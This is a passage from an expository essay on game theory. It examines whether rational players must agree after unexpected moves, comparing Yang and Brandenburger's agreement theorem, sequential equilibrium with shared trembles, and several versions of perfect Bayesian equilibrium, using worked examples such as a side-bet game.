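The example violates 1-closedness because Alice gives *b* probability 1 on learning {*b*, *c*}, but {*b*} is not one of her conditioning events. Yang and Brandenburger fix this by adding to each person's conditioning events every event to which that person gives probability 1, along with the resulting unions and intersections. They prove that this can always be done without changing the original beliefs, and that repeating it produces a 1-closed system after finitely many rounds. One round is enough in the example. Alice can then recognise *b*, *c* and *d* when they occur, Bob can recognise every state, and the common certainty of disagreement disappears.

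However, the enlargement can also break local consistency. Both enlarged families contain {*b*, *c*}, on which Alice is certain of *b* and Bob is certain of *c*. This conflict did not appear in the original families because Bob's did not contain {*b*, *c*}. Yang and Brandenburger conclude that local consistency must hold for the enlarged families, not just the original ones. Here they use a broader condition than the one in their theorem, covering every event the two families share. If we look only at the smallest shared event in each state, Alice and Bob still agree after the enlargement, because in state *b* that event is {*b*}.

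#### How the proof works

Let *C* be the set of states in which Alice's and Bob's probabilities for the event are common certainty. The proof begins by showing that *C* belongs to both families. Suppose Alice is certain of a true event. The part of her information that lies inside this event has probability 1, so by 1-closedness it is a conditioning event. But her information is the smallest conditioning event that contains the actual state, so all of it lies inside the event. Together with certainty reflection, this implies that in every state in *C*, Alice's information lies inside *C*. *C* is therefore a union of her conditioning events and belongs to her family. The same argument shows that *C* belongs to Bob's family.

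The smallest shared event *H* that contains the actual state must then lie inside *C*. *H* is made up of smallest conditioning events of Alice's, and she gives the event in question probability *q*_A in each of them. If these pieces don't overlap, the chain rule makes her probability given *H* an average of numbers that all equal *q*_A, so it is also *q*_A. If two pieces overlap, adding them counts the overlap twice. The overlap is made up of smaller pieces in which her probability is also *q*_A, so subtracting it once leaves the average unchanged. By the same reasoning, Bob's probability given *H* is *q*_B. Local consistency gives Alice and Bob the same distribution on *H*, so *q*_A and *q*_B are equal. The proof never divides by the probability of an event, so it doesn't matter whether *H* had positive probability beforehand.

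Yang and Brandenburger's second example is meant to show that agreement can hold without a common prior. Alice and Bob can both learn {*a*, *b*}, and it is then common certainty that they both think *a* and *b* each have probability 1/2. At the start, however, Alice is certain of {*a*, *b*} and Bob is certain of {*c*, *d*}.

As printed, the example does not meet the theorem's conditions. Bob initially gives {*a*, *c*, *d*} probability 1, but this event is not in his family, so his system is not 1-closed. We can repair the example by having Bob start with probability 1/4 for each state. This makes his system 1-closed and leaves his conditional beliefs on {*a*, *b*} and {*c*, *d*} unchanged, and his starting distribution still differs from Alice's. Their posteriors would fit a common prior in Harsanyi's sense, since a prior of 1/4 for each state produces them all, but Alice did not start with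 that prior.

#### Applying the theorem to the side-bet game

The same difficulty with 1-closedness arises in the side-bet game. Player 2 initially gives probability 1 to Out, and so also to {Out, L}. By 1-closedness, {Out, L} is a conditioning event. {L, R} is also a conditioning event, so their intersection, {L}, must be one too. By the same argument, so is {R}. Player 2 would therefore always know whether player 1 had chosen L or R, which contradicts the rules of the game. In general, 1-closedness makes a person fully informed in every state of any conditioning event that the person had ruled out. The theorem as stated therefore does not allow probabilities like 0.9 after a surprise.

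Yang and Brandenburger also state a version that uses common knowledge in place of common certainty. It needs only local consistency, so it applies to the side-bet game. After L, the smallest event in both players' families is {L, R}, and local consistency requires players 2 and 3 to have the same distribution there, so beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 violate it. In this game, however, the condition and the conclusion are the same, since both require the players to agree about L given {L, R}. Someone who thinks that players 2 and 3 may disagree will reject local consistency.

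The theorem is more informative when the players have different information. Suppose player 1 can choose Out or a number from 1 to 4, and everybody expects Out. If player 1 picks a number, player 2 learns whether it is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and player 3 learns whether it is odd or even. Whatever they learn, player 2 gives the event {1, 4} probability 0.5 and player 3 gives it 0.8. The two players never have the same information, and the smallest event in both families after any number is {1, 2, 3, 4}. By the chain rule, player 2 must give {1, 4} probability 0.5 given only that player 1 picked a number, and player 3 must give it 0.8. Local consistency therefore fails, and the theorem rules out the disagreement.

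However, neither player ever learns only that player 1 picked a number, so local consistency compares the beliefs the players would hold if they knew less than they do. Dekel and Gul's objection to imaginary earlier stages also applies to this comparison.

Yang and Brandenburger don't know whether their theorem holds without certainty reflection. They also leave open the case of infinitely many states, where their method breaks down because there may be no smallest conditioning event. Nor do they settle when people with such systems can have common knowledge that they agree.

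### Must players agree about a move they had all ruled out?

Aumann argues that people with the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. His argument does not depend on how likely the information was beforehand, so it applies to players 2 and 3 after L or R. Yang and Brandenburger consider conditions such as local consistency more basic than a common prior, because these conditions only concern what people would believe if they had certain information.

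Bach and Perea's doubts support the opposite view. When something happens that a theory had ruled out, the theory doesn't determine what to believe next, so two people who shared it may replace it with different ones. They could sometimes narrow the choice by asking why the unexpected move was made. Battigalli and Siniscalchi study players who do this. A player strongly believes something if they believe it at the start and continue to believe it as long as the evidence allows. A player who strongly believes that an opponent is rational will look for a purpose behind an unexpected move before treating it as a mistake.

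This does not settle the disagreement in the side-bet game. If players 2 and 3 strongly believe that player 1 is rational, they will conclude from L or R that player 1 did not expect the bet to take effect. But L and R give player 1 the same payoff whatever players 2 and 3 do, so player 1's rationality is no reason to think one move more likely than the other.

Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, responds to game theorists who sometimes wonder why it matters what would happen off the equilibrium path. He argues that deciding what to do always involves reasoning about situations that the decision maker knows will never come about. Player 1 has to compare Out with L and R even if certain to choose Out, and the comparison depends on whether players 2 and 3 would both sign. So whether player 1 should stay out depends on whether rational players must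 agree after an event that all of them had ruled out.

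## Sequential equilibrium and shared trembles

In Kreps and Wilson's sequential equilibrium, players 2 and 3 must agree about L and R even though everyone had ruled out both moves. Sequential rationality doesn't guarantee this agreement, so Kreps and Wilson also require an assessment to be consistent, meaning that the beliefs at all information sets, on and off the equilibrium path, come from a single theory of how players make mistakes.

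### How trembles produce beliefs

An assessment is consistent if we can obtain its beliefs in three steps:

1. Change the players' strategies slightly, so that every action at every information set has positive probability. Play can then reach every position in the tree.
2. Work out the belief at each information set by Bayes' rule, which now always applies.
3. Shrink the changes towards zero, so that the strategies return to the original ones, and take the limit of the beliefs.

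A sequential equilibrium is an assessment that is both consistent and sequentially rational. The small probabilities in the first step are called trembles, a term from Selten, who had studied games in which any player may choose any action by mistake.

In the side-bet game, suppose player 1 means to choose Out but chooses L with probability *e*_L and R with probability *e*_R. On learning that player 1 did not choose Out, player 2 gives L probability

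*e*_L / (*e*_L + *e*_R)

and so does player 3. Player 3 also doesn't know whether player 2 has signed, but this makes no difference. Player 2 can't tell L from R and so signs with the same probability after either. The limit depends on how fast the two trembles shrink relative to each other:

| *e*_L | *e*_R | Belief in L at *n* = 10 | Belief in L at *n* = 1,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/*n* | 1/*n* | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/2 |
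| 2/*n* | 1/*n* | 0.667 | 0.667 | 2/3 |
| 1/*n* | 1/*n*² | 0.909 | 0.999 | 1 |
| 1/*n*² | 1/*n* | 0.091 | 0.001 | 0 |

Any limit from 0 to 1 is possible, so consistency requires only that players 2 and 3 assign the same probability to L. Since no shared belief makes both of them willing to sign, the bet never takes effect in a sequential equilibrium, and player 1 no longer chooses Out. In one of the remaining equilibria, player 1 chooses L, player 2 signs and player 3 refuses.

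The result depends on both players using the same trembles. If player 2 used 9/*n* for L and 1/*n* for R, and player 3 used the reverse, their beliefs would be 0.9 and 0.1 again, and "Out, sign, sign" would survive.

Each step of the sequence has one strategy for each player, and together these strategies determine a single probability distribution over the ways the game can go. This distribution is a common prior that gives every position positive probability, and each player forms beliefs by conditioning it on their own information. Consistency therefore extends the common prior to information sets off the path.

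We can also derive these beliefs without taking the limit of a sequence. Halpern and Moses (2018), in *Characterizing Solution Concepts in Terms of Common Knowledge of Rationality*, use infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than any ordinary positive number. If player 1 chooses L with probability 2ε and R with probability ε, the belief in L is 2ε / 3ε = 2/3. Halpern and Moses consider models in which all players assign the same probabilities to the complete plays of the game, and it is common knowledge that everyone is rational up to an infinitesimal error. They prove that a strategy profile belongs to a sequential equilibrium exactly when it differs only infinitesimally from a profile that fits such a model and gives every action positive probability.

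Shared trembles also restrict the beliefs of players who never have the same information. In the earlier game with the numbers 1 to 4, player 2 learned only whether the number was in {1, 2} or {3, 4} and gave {1, 4} probability 0.5, while player 3 learned only whether it was odd or even and gave {1, 4} probability 0.8. Player 2's beliefs require 1 and 2 to be equally likely mistakes, and likewise 3 and 4. Player 3's beliefs require 1 to be four times as likely as 3, and 4 to be four times as likely as 2. Since 3 and 4 are equally likely, 1 would have to be four times as likely as 4 and therefore sixteen times as likely as 2, which contradicts player 2's beliefs. No common trembles can produce these beliefs, for the same reason that no common prior fits posteriors whose likelihood ratios around a loop do not multiply to 1.

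### A surprise move by a player who has not seen the coin

Consistency can restrict beliefs even when only one player has to interpret an unexpected move. Suppose Nature tosses a fair coin and shows the result to nobody. Player 1 then chooses In or Out, and Out gives player 1 a payoff of 2. After In, player 2 either bets on heads or declines. The bet gives player 2 a payoff of 1 on heads and −2 on tails. Player 1 gets 0 if player 2 bets and 3 if player 2 declines.

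Under the strategies "Out, bet", In has probability zero, so Bayes' rule does not restrict player 2's belief after In. If player 2 then gave heads probability 0.9, betting would have an expected payoff of 0.7, and player 1 would be right to stay out.

Now let player 1 choose In by mistake with probability *e*. Player 1 has not seen the coin, so *e* must be the same for heads and tails. Player 2's belief in heads after In is

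(1/2 × *e*) / (1/2 × *e* + 1/2 × *e*) = 1/2

This holds for every *e*, so it also holds in the limit. Player 2 would expect to lose 0.5 by betting, so player 2 declines, and player 1 then prefers In. Player 2 keeps the prior for the coin because player 1's mistake can't reveal information player 1 doesn't have. Weaker definitions of equilibrium can impose this rule directly, without trembles.

If player 1 had seen the coin, the probability of a mistake could be *e*_H after heads and *e*_T after tails. Player 2's belief in heads would be *e*_H / (*e*_H + *e*_T), which could again have any limit, and "Out, bet" would be a sequential equilibrium.

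### Why players should share a theory of mistakes

Battigalli (2026) explains in the lecture slides *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* that game theorists have proposed different ways of linking the beliefs of different players because they wanted more than Bayes' rule. One extra assumption was that players "update in the same way", and another was that beliefs about different opponents are independent. Consistency combines these two with a third, that the right beliefs are limits of beliefs in nearby games. Only the first assumption matters in the side-bet game.

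Players can't learn a shared theory of mistakes from experience, because the trembles vanish in a sequential equilibrium. If player 1 really did make mistakes now and then, L and R would be on the equilibrium path. Milchtaich (2026) objects in *Agnostic Sequential Rationality* that beliefs at unreached information sets are never tested, so they are not self-sustaining conventions, as equilibrium strategies are supposed to be.

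The trembles are also hard to take literally, since players ignore them when choosing what to do. Battigalli (1996) points out in *Strategic Independence and Perfect Bayesian Equilibria* that they have no direct role in sequential rationality. In the side-bet game, "L, refuse, refuse" is a sequential equilibrium because player 2 gains nothing by signing if player 3 is certain to refuse. If player 3 might sign by mistake, player 2 would rather sign, because the bet pays player 2 after L. Selten's trembling-hand perfect equilibrium excludes this equilibrium because it also requires strategies to be good responses to the trembles. Battigalli concludes that sequential equilibrium needs a justification for consistency that does not rely on trembles.

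The trembles also need not reflect the players' motives. *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille 2025) studies two players who take turns choosing between a safe option and a risky one. Each sees the other's choices but not the results. A success proves that the risky option is good, so a successful player should choose it forever. Yet in one sequential equilibrium, when a player who has tried the risky option unexpectedly switches to the safe one, the other concludes that the first player must have succeeded. For a successful player, switching is strictly dominated, meaning that it is worse than another choice whatever the opponent does. Consistency allows the belief because the trembles of successful players may be far more likely than those of unsuccessful ones. Renault and colleagues exclude such beliefs by a separate condition.

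Shared trembles only express Aumann's premise about people with the same information in a form that is easy to calculate with. A defender of shared trembles can still appeal to that premise, but the trembles give no new reason to accept it.

### Independence and limits

Independence is a separate assumption, because players could share a theory in which mistakes are linked. Suppose player 1 secretly chooses *a* or *b*, and player 2, without knowing this choice, chooses Stop or Go. Everybody expects *a* and Stop, but player 3 sees Go. If players 1 and 2 make mistakes independently, with probabilities *e*₁ and *e*₂, player 3's belief that player 1 chose *b* is

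*e*₁*e*₂ / *e*₂ = *e*₁

which goes to zero. One surprise is no reason to suspect another. But suppose mistakes usually happen when something distracts both players at once, so that *b* and Go occur together with probability *e*, and *a* and Go with probability *e*². Player 3's belief in *b* is then 1 / (1 + *e*), which goes to 1. Everyone could agree on this theory, but Kreps and Wilson's definition excludes it because players in each perturbed game choose separately. Battigalli's 1996 paper opens with a game of this form, in which one equilibrium depends on player 3 thinking that both of the others may have deviated.

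Taking limits works well in finite games but causes problems in infinite ones. Myerson and Reny (2015) discuss an example in *Sequential Equilibrium in Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Types and Actions*. Player 1 chooses a number between −1 and 1. Players 3 and 4 see it, and each prefers one action if it is negative and another if it is positive. Player 1 wants their actions to match but to be unpredictable to player 2, and also wants to stay close to 0. The best plan is to randomise between tiny negative and tiny positive numbers. In the limit, player 1 chooses 0, and players 3 and 4 seem to randomise yet always match. No combination of strategies produces this outcome, because players 3 and 4 have nothing to coordinate on when both have seen 0.

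Myerson and Reny also find that approximating an infinite game with finite games can produce the wrong equilibria, because restricting the available actions can create new ways to signal. Instead, they give positive probability to finite sets of events that players can observe, require almost optimal play after each event, and take the limit of the resulting probabilities of outcomes.

### Consistent beliefs that no strategy profile produces

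Kreps and Wilson claimed that consistent beliefs are also structurally consistent, meaning that for each information set, some strategy profile (a list of one strategy per player) reaches the set with positive probability and produces the belief there by Bayes' rule. Kreps and Ramey (1987) showed in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that this is false.

A small example shows how it can fail. Players 1 and 2 each choose Stay or Leave, and everyone expects both to stay. Player 3 learns only that at least one of them left. If each leaves by mistake with probability *e*, player 3's beliefs are:

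| What happened | Probability | Belief at *e* = 0.01 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only player 1 left | *e*(1 − *e*) | 0.4975 | 1/2 |
| Only player 2 left | *e*(1 − *e*) | 0.4975 | 1/2 |
| Both left | *e*² | 0.005 | 0 |

The beliefs in the last column are consistent, but no strategy profile produces them. If both players leave with positive probability, they sometimes leave together. If only one of them does, player 3 can't think that the other might have left alone.

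Another game, which Milchtaich takes from Kreps and Ramey, shows that the problem can affect what players expect to happen next. A coin toss decides whether the players move in the order 1, 2, 3 or 3, 2, 1, and nobody learns the result. The first player can quit, which ends the game and gives players 1 and 3 a payoff of 1 each, or proceed. If the first player proceeds, player 2 can guess who moved first or pass:

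| Player 2's choice | Player 2 | Players 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct guess | 3 | 0 each |
| Wrong guess | 0 | 3 each |
| Pass | 2 | 0 each |

After a pass, the last player also chooses between quitting and proceeding, but the payoffs are the same either way.

Players 1 and 3 quit in every Nash equilibrium. Quitting is optimal for them only if player 2 would make each guess with probability at most 1/3, so player 2 must pass with probability at least 1/3. Let *p* be the probability player 2 assigns to player 1 having moved first. Passing is optimal only if 3*p* and 3(1 − *p*) are both at most 2, so *p* must be between 1/3 and 2/3.

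Equal trembles by players 1 and 3 make *p* equal to 1/2, so this belief is consistent. But a single strategy profile can produce it only if both players sometimes proceed. The last player can't tell whether he is moving first or last, so he would also sometimes proceed after a pass. Under sequential rationality, however, player 2 assumes that the last player will follow the equilibrium strategy and quit. Player 2's belief about earlier moves therefore conflicts with player 2's expectation about the last player's move.

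Kreps and Ramey avoid the problem by allowing an average of several profiles. Player 2 could then think it equally likely that only player 1 had deviated or that only player 3 had. Every consistent assessment satisfies this weaker condition. But averaging correlates the deviations of players 1 and 3, which Kreps and Ramey saw as conflicting with the idea that players choose independently.

Battigalli disagrees, and argues that structural consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for independence. The example with Stay and Leave supports him. If we throw two dice and learn that at least one shows a six, the results become correlated even though the dice didn't influence each other, because if the first die doesn't show a six, the second must. In the same way, player 3 can think that players 1 and 2 make mistakes independently, and still infer from one having stayed that the other left.

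### Independence without trembles

Battigalli replaces trembles with a condition on a conditional probability system, which gives beliefs even after events of probability zero. For two players, it says that

*p*(player 1 chooses *a*, given that player 1's choice is in *B* and player 2 chooses *c*)

must have the same value if we replace *c* with any other choice *d*. Information about player 2 alone is therefore irrelevant to beliefs about player 1 alone, even if it is a complete surprise. The general condition applies in the same way to any two separate groups of players.

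Milchtaich gives an example of beliefs that this rules out. Four players each choose L or R, and everybody expects all four to choose R. Player 5 learns that exactly two chose L. Suppose player 5 then believes that the two were either players 1 and 2 or players 3 and 4, with equal probability. If player 5 learned that player 1 chose L and player 4 did not, the other player who chose L would have to be player 2, but if player 5 learned that player 4 chose L and player 1 did not, it would have to be player 3. Information about players 1 and 4 would thus change how likely player 2 is to have chosen L relative to player 3, which violates Battigalli's condition.

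Trembles exclude this belief too. Write *p*₁₂ for the probability that players 1 and 2 were the ones who chose L, and so on. Independent trembles always give

*p*₁₂ × *p*₃₄ = *p*₁₃ × *p*₂₄ = *p*₁₄ × *p*₂₃

because each product contains the same four mistakes. The suspicious belief makes the first product 1/4 and the other two 0.

Battigalli proves that every consistent assessment satisfies his condition. The converse holds in games with observable deviators, where anyone at an unexpected information set can tell which players must have deviated. The side-bet game is one, since only player 1 can cause players 2 and 3 to be asked to sign. Battigalli offers the condition as a benchmark with a clear meaning. He does not claim that players' beliefs should always be independent in this sense, and he finds Kreps and Ramey's case for expecting correlated moves after a deviation quite convincing.

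In other games, his condition can hold when consistency fails. Kohlberg and Reny (1997), in *Independence on relative probability spaces and consistent assessments in game trees*, fully characterise consistency using relative probabilities, which compare how likely any two events are even if both have probability zero. As Battigalli describes their approach, an outside observer considers many independent copies of the same game, and it doesn't matter in which copy a player took a given action. An assessment is consistent exactly when the observer's beliefs about one copy can be extended in this way to any number of copies.

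We can derive the equation for the four players from two copies. In one record, players 1 and 2 choose L in the first copy and players 3 and 4 do so in the second. In another, players 1 and 3 choose L in the first copy and players 2 and 4 do so in the second. Each player chooses L once in both records, and the records differ only in the copy in which players 2 and 3 choose it. The observer must therefore consider the records equally likely, which gives *p*₁₂ × *p*₃₄ = *p*₁₃ × *p*₂₄ without using trembles.

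These results give the independence part of consistency a meaning of its own. They give less support to the Harsanyi doctrine, because both start from a single set of beliefs, held by one outside observer or shared by all the players. If players 2 and 3 each had their own system, both systems could satisfy Battigalli's condition even if one gave L probability 0.9 and the other gave it 0.1.

### Strategies that are optimal under every consistent belief

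Milchtaich avoids choosing among the consistent beliefs. A strategy profile is an agnostic sequential equilibrium if it is a sequential equilibrium with every belief system consistent with it. A player may plan an action at an unreached information set only if no other action would be better under any of these beliefs.

For each information set, Milchtaich looks for the smallest sets of deviations that would explain how play got there. He calls the belief that follows from such an explanation strongly consistent. Every consistent belief is an average of strongly consistent ones, and a player's expected payoff is the same average of the payoffs under them. An action that is best under each strongly consistent belief is therefore best under all consistent beliefs, so it is enough to check the few that are strongly consistent.

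In the side-bet game with Out as the equilibrium move, L alone or R alone would explain why players 2 and 3 have to act, so the strongly consistent beliefs give L probability 1 or 0. Signing is bad for player 2 if player 3 signs and L has probability 0, and bad for player 3 if player 2 signs and L has probability 1, so "Out, sign, sign" fails at both players' information sets. "L, sign, refuse" is an agnostic sequential equilibrium because play reaches every information set and Bayes' rule determines all the beliefs.

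Players in an agnostic sequential equilibrium don't need to agree about unexpected moves. Each player's plan is optimal under every consistent belief, so it remains optimal even if players hold different consistent beliefs. A modeler who uses this concept can leave open whether the Harsanyi doctrine applies off the path.

The disadvantage is that some games have no agnostic sequential equilibrium. In one of Milchtaich's examples, player 1 chooses Out, L or R, and player 2 then chooses *l* or *r* without knowing whether the move was L or R:

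| Moves | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Out | α | 2 |
| L, then *l* | 2 | 1 |
| L, then *r* | 0 | 0 |
| R, then *l* | 2 | 0 |
| R, then *r* | 0 | 1 |

If α is 1, "Out, *r*" is a sequential equilibrium, supported by the belief that player 1 would have deviated to R. It is not agnostic, because *l* would be better if player 1 had deviated to L. "L, *l*" is agnostic. If α is 3, player 1 should choose Out whatever player 2 plans. The game then has no agnostic sequential equilibrium, because *l* is wrong after R, *r* is wrong after L, and randomising is wrong after both. Kreps and Ramey's game has none either, because passing is never optimal for a player who is certain who moved first.

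Milchtaich's remedy is to leave some choices unspecified. When α is 3, the solution specifies only that player 1 chooses Out, which is enough to determine the outcome. He also considers restricting acceptable beliefs to those that make sense given the deviating player's interests. This restriction can help a profile qualify as agnostic and never prevents it from qualifying, but it can disqualify a sequential equilibrium.

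### Shared perturbations in a market for lemons

Economists and computer scientists still use shared trembles in applied models. *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons* (Durvasula and Roughgarden, 2026) studies a seller who proposes a price to a buyer. The seller may have private information about the item's quality, so the buyer can learn something about quality from the price. The buyer must also have a belief about quality at prices that no seller would quote in equilibrium.

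These beliefs can determine how much the traders trade. In one of their examples, quality is uniform between 0 and 1, and the seller learns only whether it is at most some threshold *t*. Each trader values the item at its quality times a personal factor between 1/2 and 1. In one equilibrium, the buyer takes every offer as a sign of low quality, so sellers with good news do not trade. With *t* = 0.1, the traders then realise less than 1% of the possible gains from trade. Trembles support the beliefs about unused prices if sellers with good news are far less likely to quote such a price by mistake than sellers with bad news.

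Durvasula and Roughgarden prove a limit on how bad such equilibria can be. Every sequential equilibrium achieves at least π² / 4*e* of the possible gains (here *e* is the constant 2.718) if the buyer has no private information, the worst news has probability at least π, and the distributions meet certain conditions. The proof uses only the fact that, at any price, the buyer must expect at least the quality that the worst news would imply.

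Shared trembles matter when the buyer also has a private signal. Sequential equilibrium then requires the buyer to use the same sequence of trembles whichever signal he has received. The sequence gives the probability that a seller with each kind of news quotes each price, and these probabilities can't depend on the buyer's signal because the seller doesn't see it.

Suppose sellers with bad news are twice as likely as sellers with good news to quote some unexpected price. On seeing the price, a buyer whose own signal puts the probability of bad news at 1/2 raises it to 2/3, and a buyer whose signal puts it at 1/4 raises it to 2/5. The odds double in both cases, so the buyers' beliefs differ only because their signals do. If the trembles could be different for each buyer signal, the first buyer could treat the price as proof of good news while the second treated it as proof of bad news.

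## Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and partial agreement off the path

Shared trembles make players agree about unexpected moves, treat mistakes as independent and keep using Bayes' rule after a surprise. Game theorists who want only some of these properties use "perfect Bayesian equilibrium" for a family of concepts, and Milchtaich calls the notion "somewhat nebulous". Every version requires sequential rationality, and Bayes' rule on the equilibrium path, but they differ in what they require of beliefs off the path.

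Some of the conditions that perfect Bayesian equilibrium places on beliefs link one player's beliefs at different points in the game. Others link the beliefs of different players, and only these are versions of the Harsanyi doctrine.

### Bayes' rule only on the path

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, or weak sequential equilibrium, does not restrict beliefs at information sets off the path. On the path, everyone applies Bayes' rule to the same strategies and chance probabilities, so players with the same information agree. The concept therefore requires agreement only where the ordinary common prior does. In the side-bet game, "Out, sign, sign" is a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, because players 2 and 3 may hold beliefs of 0.9 and 0.1 after a move that had probability zero.

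It also allows a belief that contradicts the strategy a player is supposed to expect. Suppose player 1 can choose Out and get 2, or choose In. After In, player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 chooses *l* or *r* without seeing that choice:

| Moves after In | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L, *l* | 3 | 1 |
| L, *r* | 1 | 0 |
| R, *l* | 0 | 0 |
| R, *r* | 0 | 1 |

L is better than R for player 1 whatever player 2 does. Player 2 should therefore expect L and answer *l*, and player 1 should choose In and get 3. But in one weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, player 1 chooses Out and plans L after In, while player 2 plans *r* because he would be certain after In that player 1 had chosen R. Subgame perfection excludes this equilibrium, since a subgame begins after In and "L, *r*" is not an equilibrium of it. Bonanno's textbook accordingly presents weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium as a first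 attempt.

Modelers sometimes add a rule for choosing beliefs off the path. Rasmusen compares several such rules in a game about admission to a PhD programme in economics. Ten percent of possible applicants love economics and the rest hate it, and the university can't tell them apart. Admitting a student who loves economics gives the university and the student 20 each, and admitting one who hates it gives them −10 each. A rejected applicant gets −1. In one equilibrium, nobody applies because the university would reject any applicant.

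Under "passive conjectures", the university keeps its prior when someone applies unexpectedly, so it thinks the applicant is a hater with probability 0.9, expects to lose 7 by admitting, and rejects. Under the "intuitive criterion" of Cho and Kreps, the university gives probability zero to any type that could not gain from applying, whatever the university believed. Haters could not gain, so the university concludes that the applicant is a lover, and the equilibrium fails.

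Each rule applies to a single observer, but two universities that both followed it would agree, because it allows only one belief. The intuitive criterion does not force agreement in the side-bet game, because player 1's payoffs are the same after L and R.

### Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions

Fudenberg and Tirole (1991), in *Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium*, gave a precise definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium for multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types. In these games Nature first draws each player's type independently, and each player learns only his own. The players then act in periods, and everyone observes all the actions after each period. Subgame perfection has no effect here because, as Manea (2010) explains in *14.126 Game Theory*, the only subgame is the whole game. To analyse play from a later period as a game of its own, one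 must first specify what the players then believe about each other's types.

Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions on these beliefs are as follows:

- Players update by Bayes' rule from one period to the next whenever they can, even if their current beliefs followed a surprise.
- What others conclude about a player from one period's actions depends only on what they believed before and on that player's own action.
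- Beliefs about the types of different players stay independent.
- Everyone else has the same belief about a given player's type.

Like the chain rule for conditional probability systems, the first condition does not restrict beliefs immediately after a probability-zero event, but it requires updating by Bayes' rule from then on.

Game theorists call the condition about a player's own action "no signaling what you don't know". If player 3 does something unexpected, nobody may change their beliefs about player 2's type in response, because player 3 doesn't know that type.

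Bayesian updating, no signaling and independence each restrict the beliefs of a single observer, and only the last condition in the list compares the beliefs of two observers. To see how much this last condition matters, we can turn the side-bet game into a game of this class. Nature makes player 1 type L or type R with equal probability, and only player 1 learns which. Player 1 then chooses Out or In, and everyone sees the choice. After In, players 2 and 3 decide whether to sign, with the same payoffs as before.

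Suppose both types of player 1 choose Out, and players 2 and 3 plan to sign. After In, player 2 assigns probability 0.9 to type L and player 3 assigns it 0.1. Bayes' rule does not restrict these beliefs because In had probability zero. Player 1 knows his own type, so his move may reveal it. The independence condition holds trivially because players 2 and 3 have only one type each. The beliefs therefore satisfy the three conditions that apply to each observer separately, and only the requirement that players 2 and 3 share the same belief excludes them.

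The conditions apply to one observer at a time, but they can still produce agreement indirectly. If player 1 had to choose before learning his type, choosing In could reveal nothing about it, just as the surprise move revealed nothing when the player making it had not seen the coin. Players 2 and 3 would have no reason to change their shared prior of 1/2, so they would still agree, and both would refuse to sign.

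### Where the concept differs from sequential equilibrium

Fudenberg and Tirole proved that, within this class of games, their version of perfect Bayesian equilibrium coincides with sequential equilibrium if each player has at most two types or if there are only two periods. Otherwise, it can allow equilibria that are not sequential.

A game with three types and three periods shows the difference. Player 1 is type A, B or C with equal probability. In the first period, type A chooses *a*, and types B and C choose *b*. In the second, type A chooses *x*, while types B and C each choose *y* and *z* with equal probability. Player 2 responds in the third period.

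Suppose player 2 sees *a* and then *y*. After *a*, player 2 was certain of type A, but type A never chooses *y*, so Bayes' rule does not apply. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions let player 2 become certain of type B after *y*, and certain of type C after *z*.

Trembles can't produce both beliefs. If types B and C choose *a* by mistake with probabilities *e*_B and *e*_C, the ratio of B to C is

(*e*_B × 1/2) / (*e*_C × 1/2) = *e*_B / *e*_C

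after *y*, and the same after *z*. Certainty of B after *y* requires this ratio to grow without limit, and certainty of C after *z* requires it to go to zero. Sequential equilibrium in effect applies Bayes' rule to the relative probabilities of types that the observer had already ruled out. With only two types, no more than one can be ruled out, so there is no such ratio. With two periods, every type still has positive probability when the first surprise comes.

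This difference is unrelated to agreement between players. Trembles would exclude the belief in B after *y* and in C after *z* even if all observers shared it.

### Watson's plain consistency

Many applications fall outside Fudenberg and Tirole's class of games. For these, Watson's *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium: Consistency Conditions for Practical Definitions* (2025, replacing a 2017 draft) proposes a condition called plain consistency, which applies to two consecutive information sets of the same player. Suppose that at the earlier one the player regards one part of the others' behaviour as independent of the rest, and then receives separate information about each. If the information about the first part had positive probability, the player must update beliefs about that part by Bayes' rule, even if the information about the rest had probability zero.

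In one example, everyone expects player 1 to choose *a*. Player 2, who doesn't see this choice, chooses *c*, *d* or *e* with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Player 3 then learns that player 1 chose something else and that player 2 did not choose *c*. Plain consistency requires player 3 to give *d* probability 0.2 / 0.8 = 1/4, because player 1's unexpected choice is no reason to change the ratio between *d* and *e*.

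Watson's main application is to games in which one player arranges for others to receive information. In a simplified version of one of his examples, a seller's product is good or bad with equal probability, and neither the seller nor the buyer knows which. The seller chooses a test, and the buyer sees the choice and the result. Buying gives the buyer 1 if the product is good and −2 if it is bad. An accurate test always gives the right result. A lenient test passes every good product and 40% of the bad ones.

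A buyer who keeps the prior of 1/2 and sees a pass on the lenient test believes the product is good with probability 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.2) = 5/7, so buying has an expected value of 1/7. The seller makes a sale with probability 0.7 under the lenient test and 0.5 under the accurate one, and so prefers the lenient test. But in a weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the seller can choose the accurate test because the buyer would take the choice of the lenient one as proof that the product is bad. The buyer would then be treating the seller's choice as evidence of the product's quality, which the seller doesn't know. Plain consistency excludes this belief without using trembles, so the condition also works when there are infinitely many tests to choose from.

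Watson notes that under plain consistency, two players may update differently even when they receive the same information. In the side-bet game, both players begin certain that player 1 will choose Out, so they assign probability zero to L or R. If they then learn that player 1 chose L or R, plain consistency does not restrict their beliefs about which one it was. "Out, sign, sign" is therefore a plain perfect Bayesian equilibrium.

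Even so, the condition implies subgame perfection, so ruling out the bad equilibrium with In and Out does not require players to agree about surprises. Watson also gives a stronger version in which all beliefs come from a single conditional probability system. In finite games of Fudenberg and Tirole's class, every equilibrium under this version has the same outcome distribution as some sequential equilibrium.

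### A common system without independent mistakes

*Conditional Probability Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium* (Merotto and Wolitzky, 2026) keeps agreement but drops independence. It requires sequential rationality, and it requires all players' beliefs to follow from one conditional probability system over the ways the game can end. This system must fit the equilibrium strategies from any position that the player moving there thinks possible. Players may believe anything immediately after a surprise, as long as they all believe the same thing given the same information.

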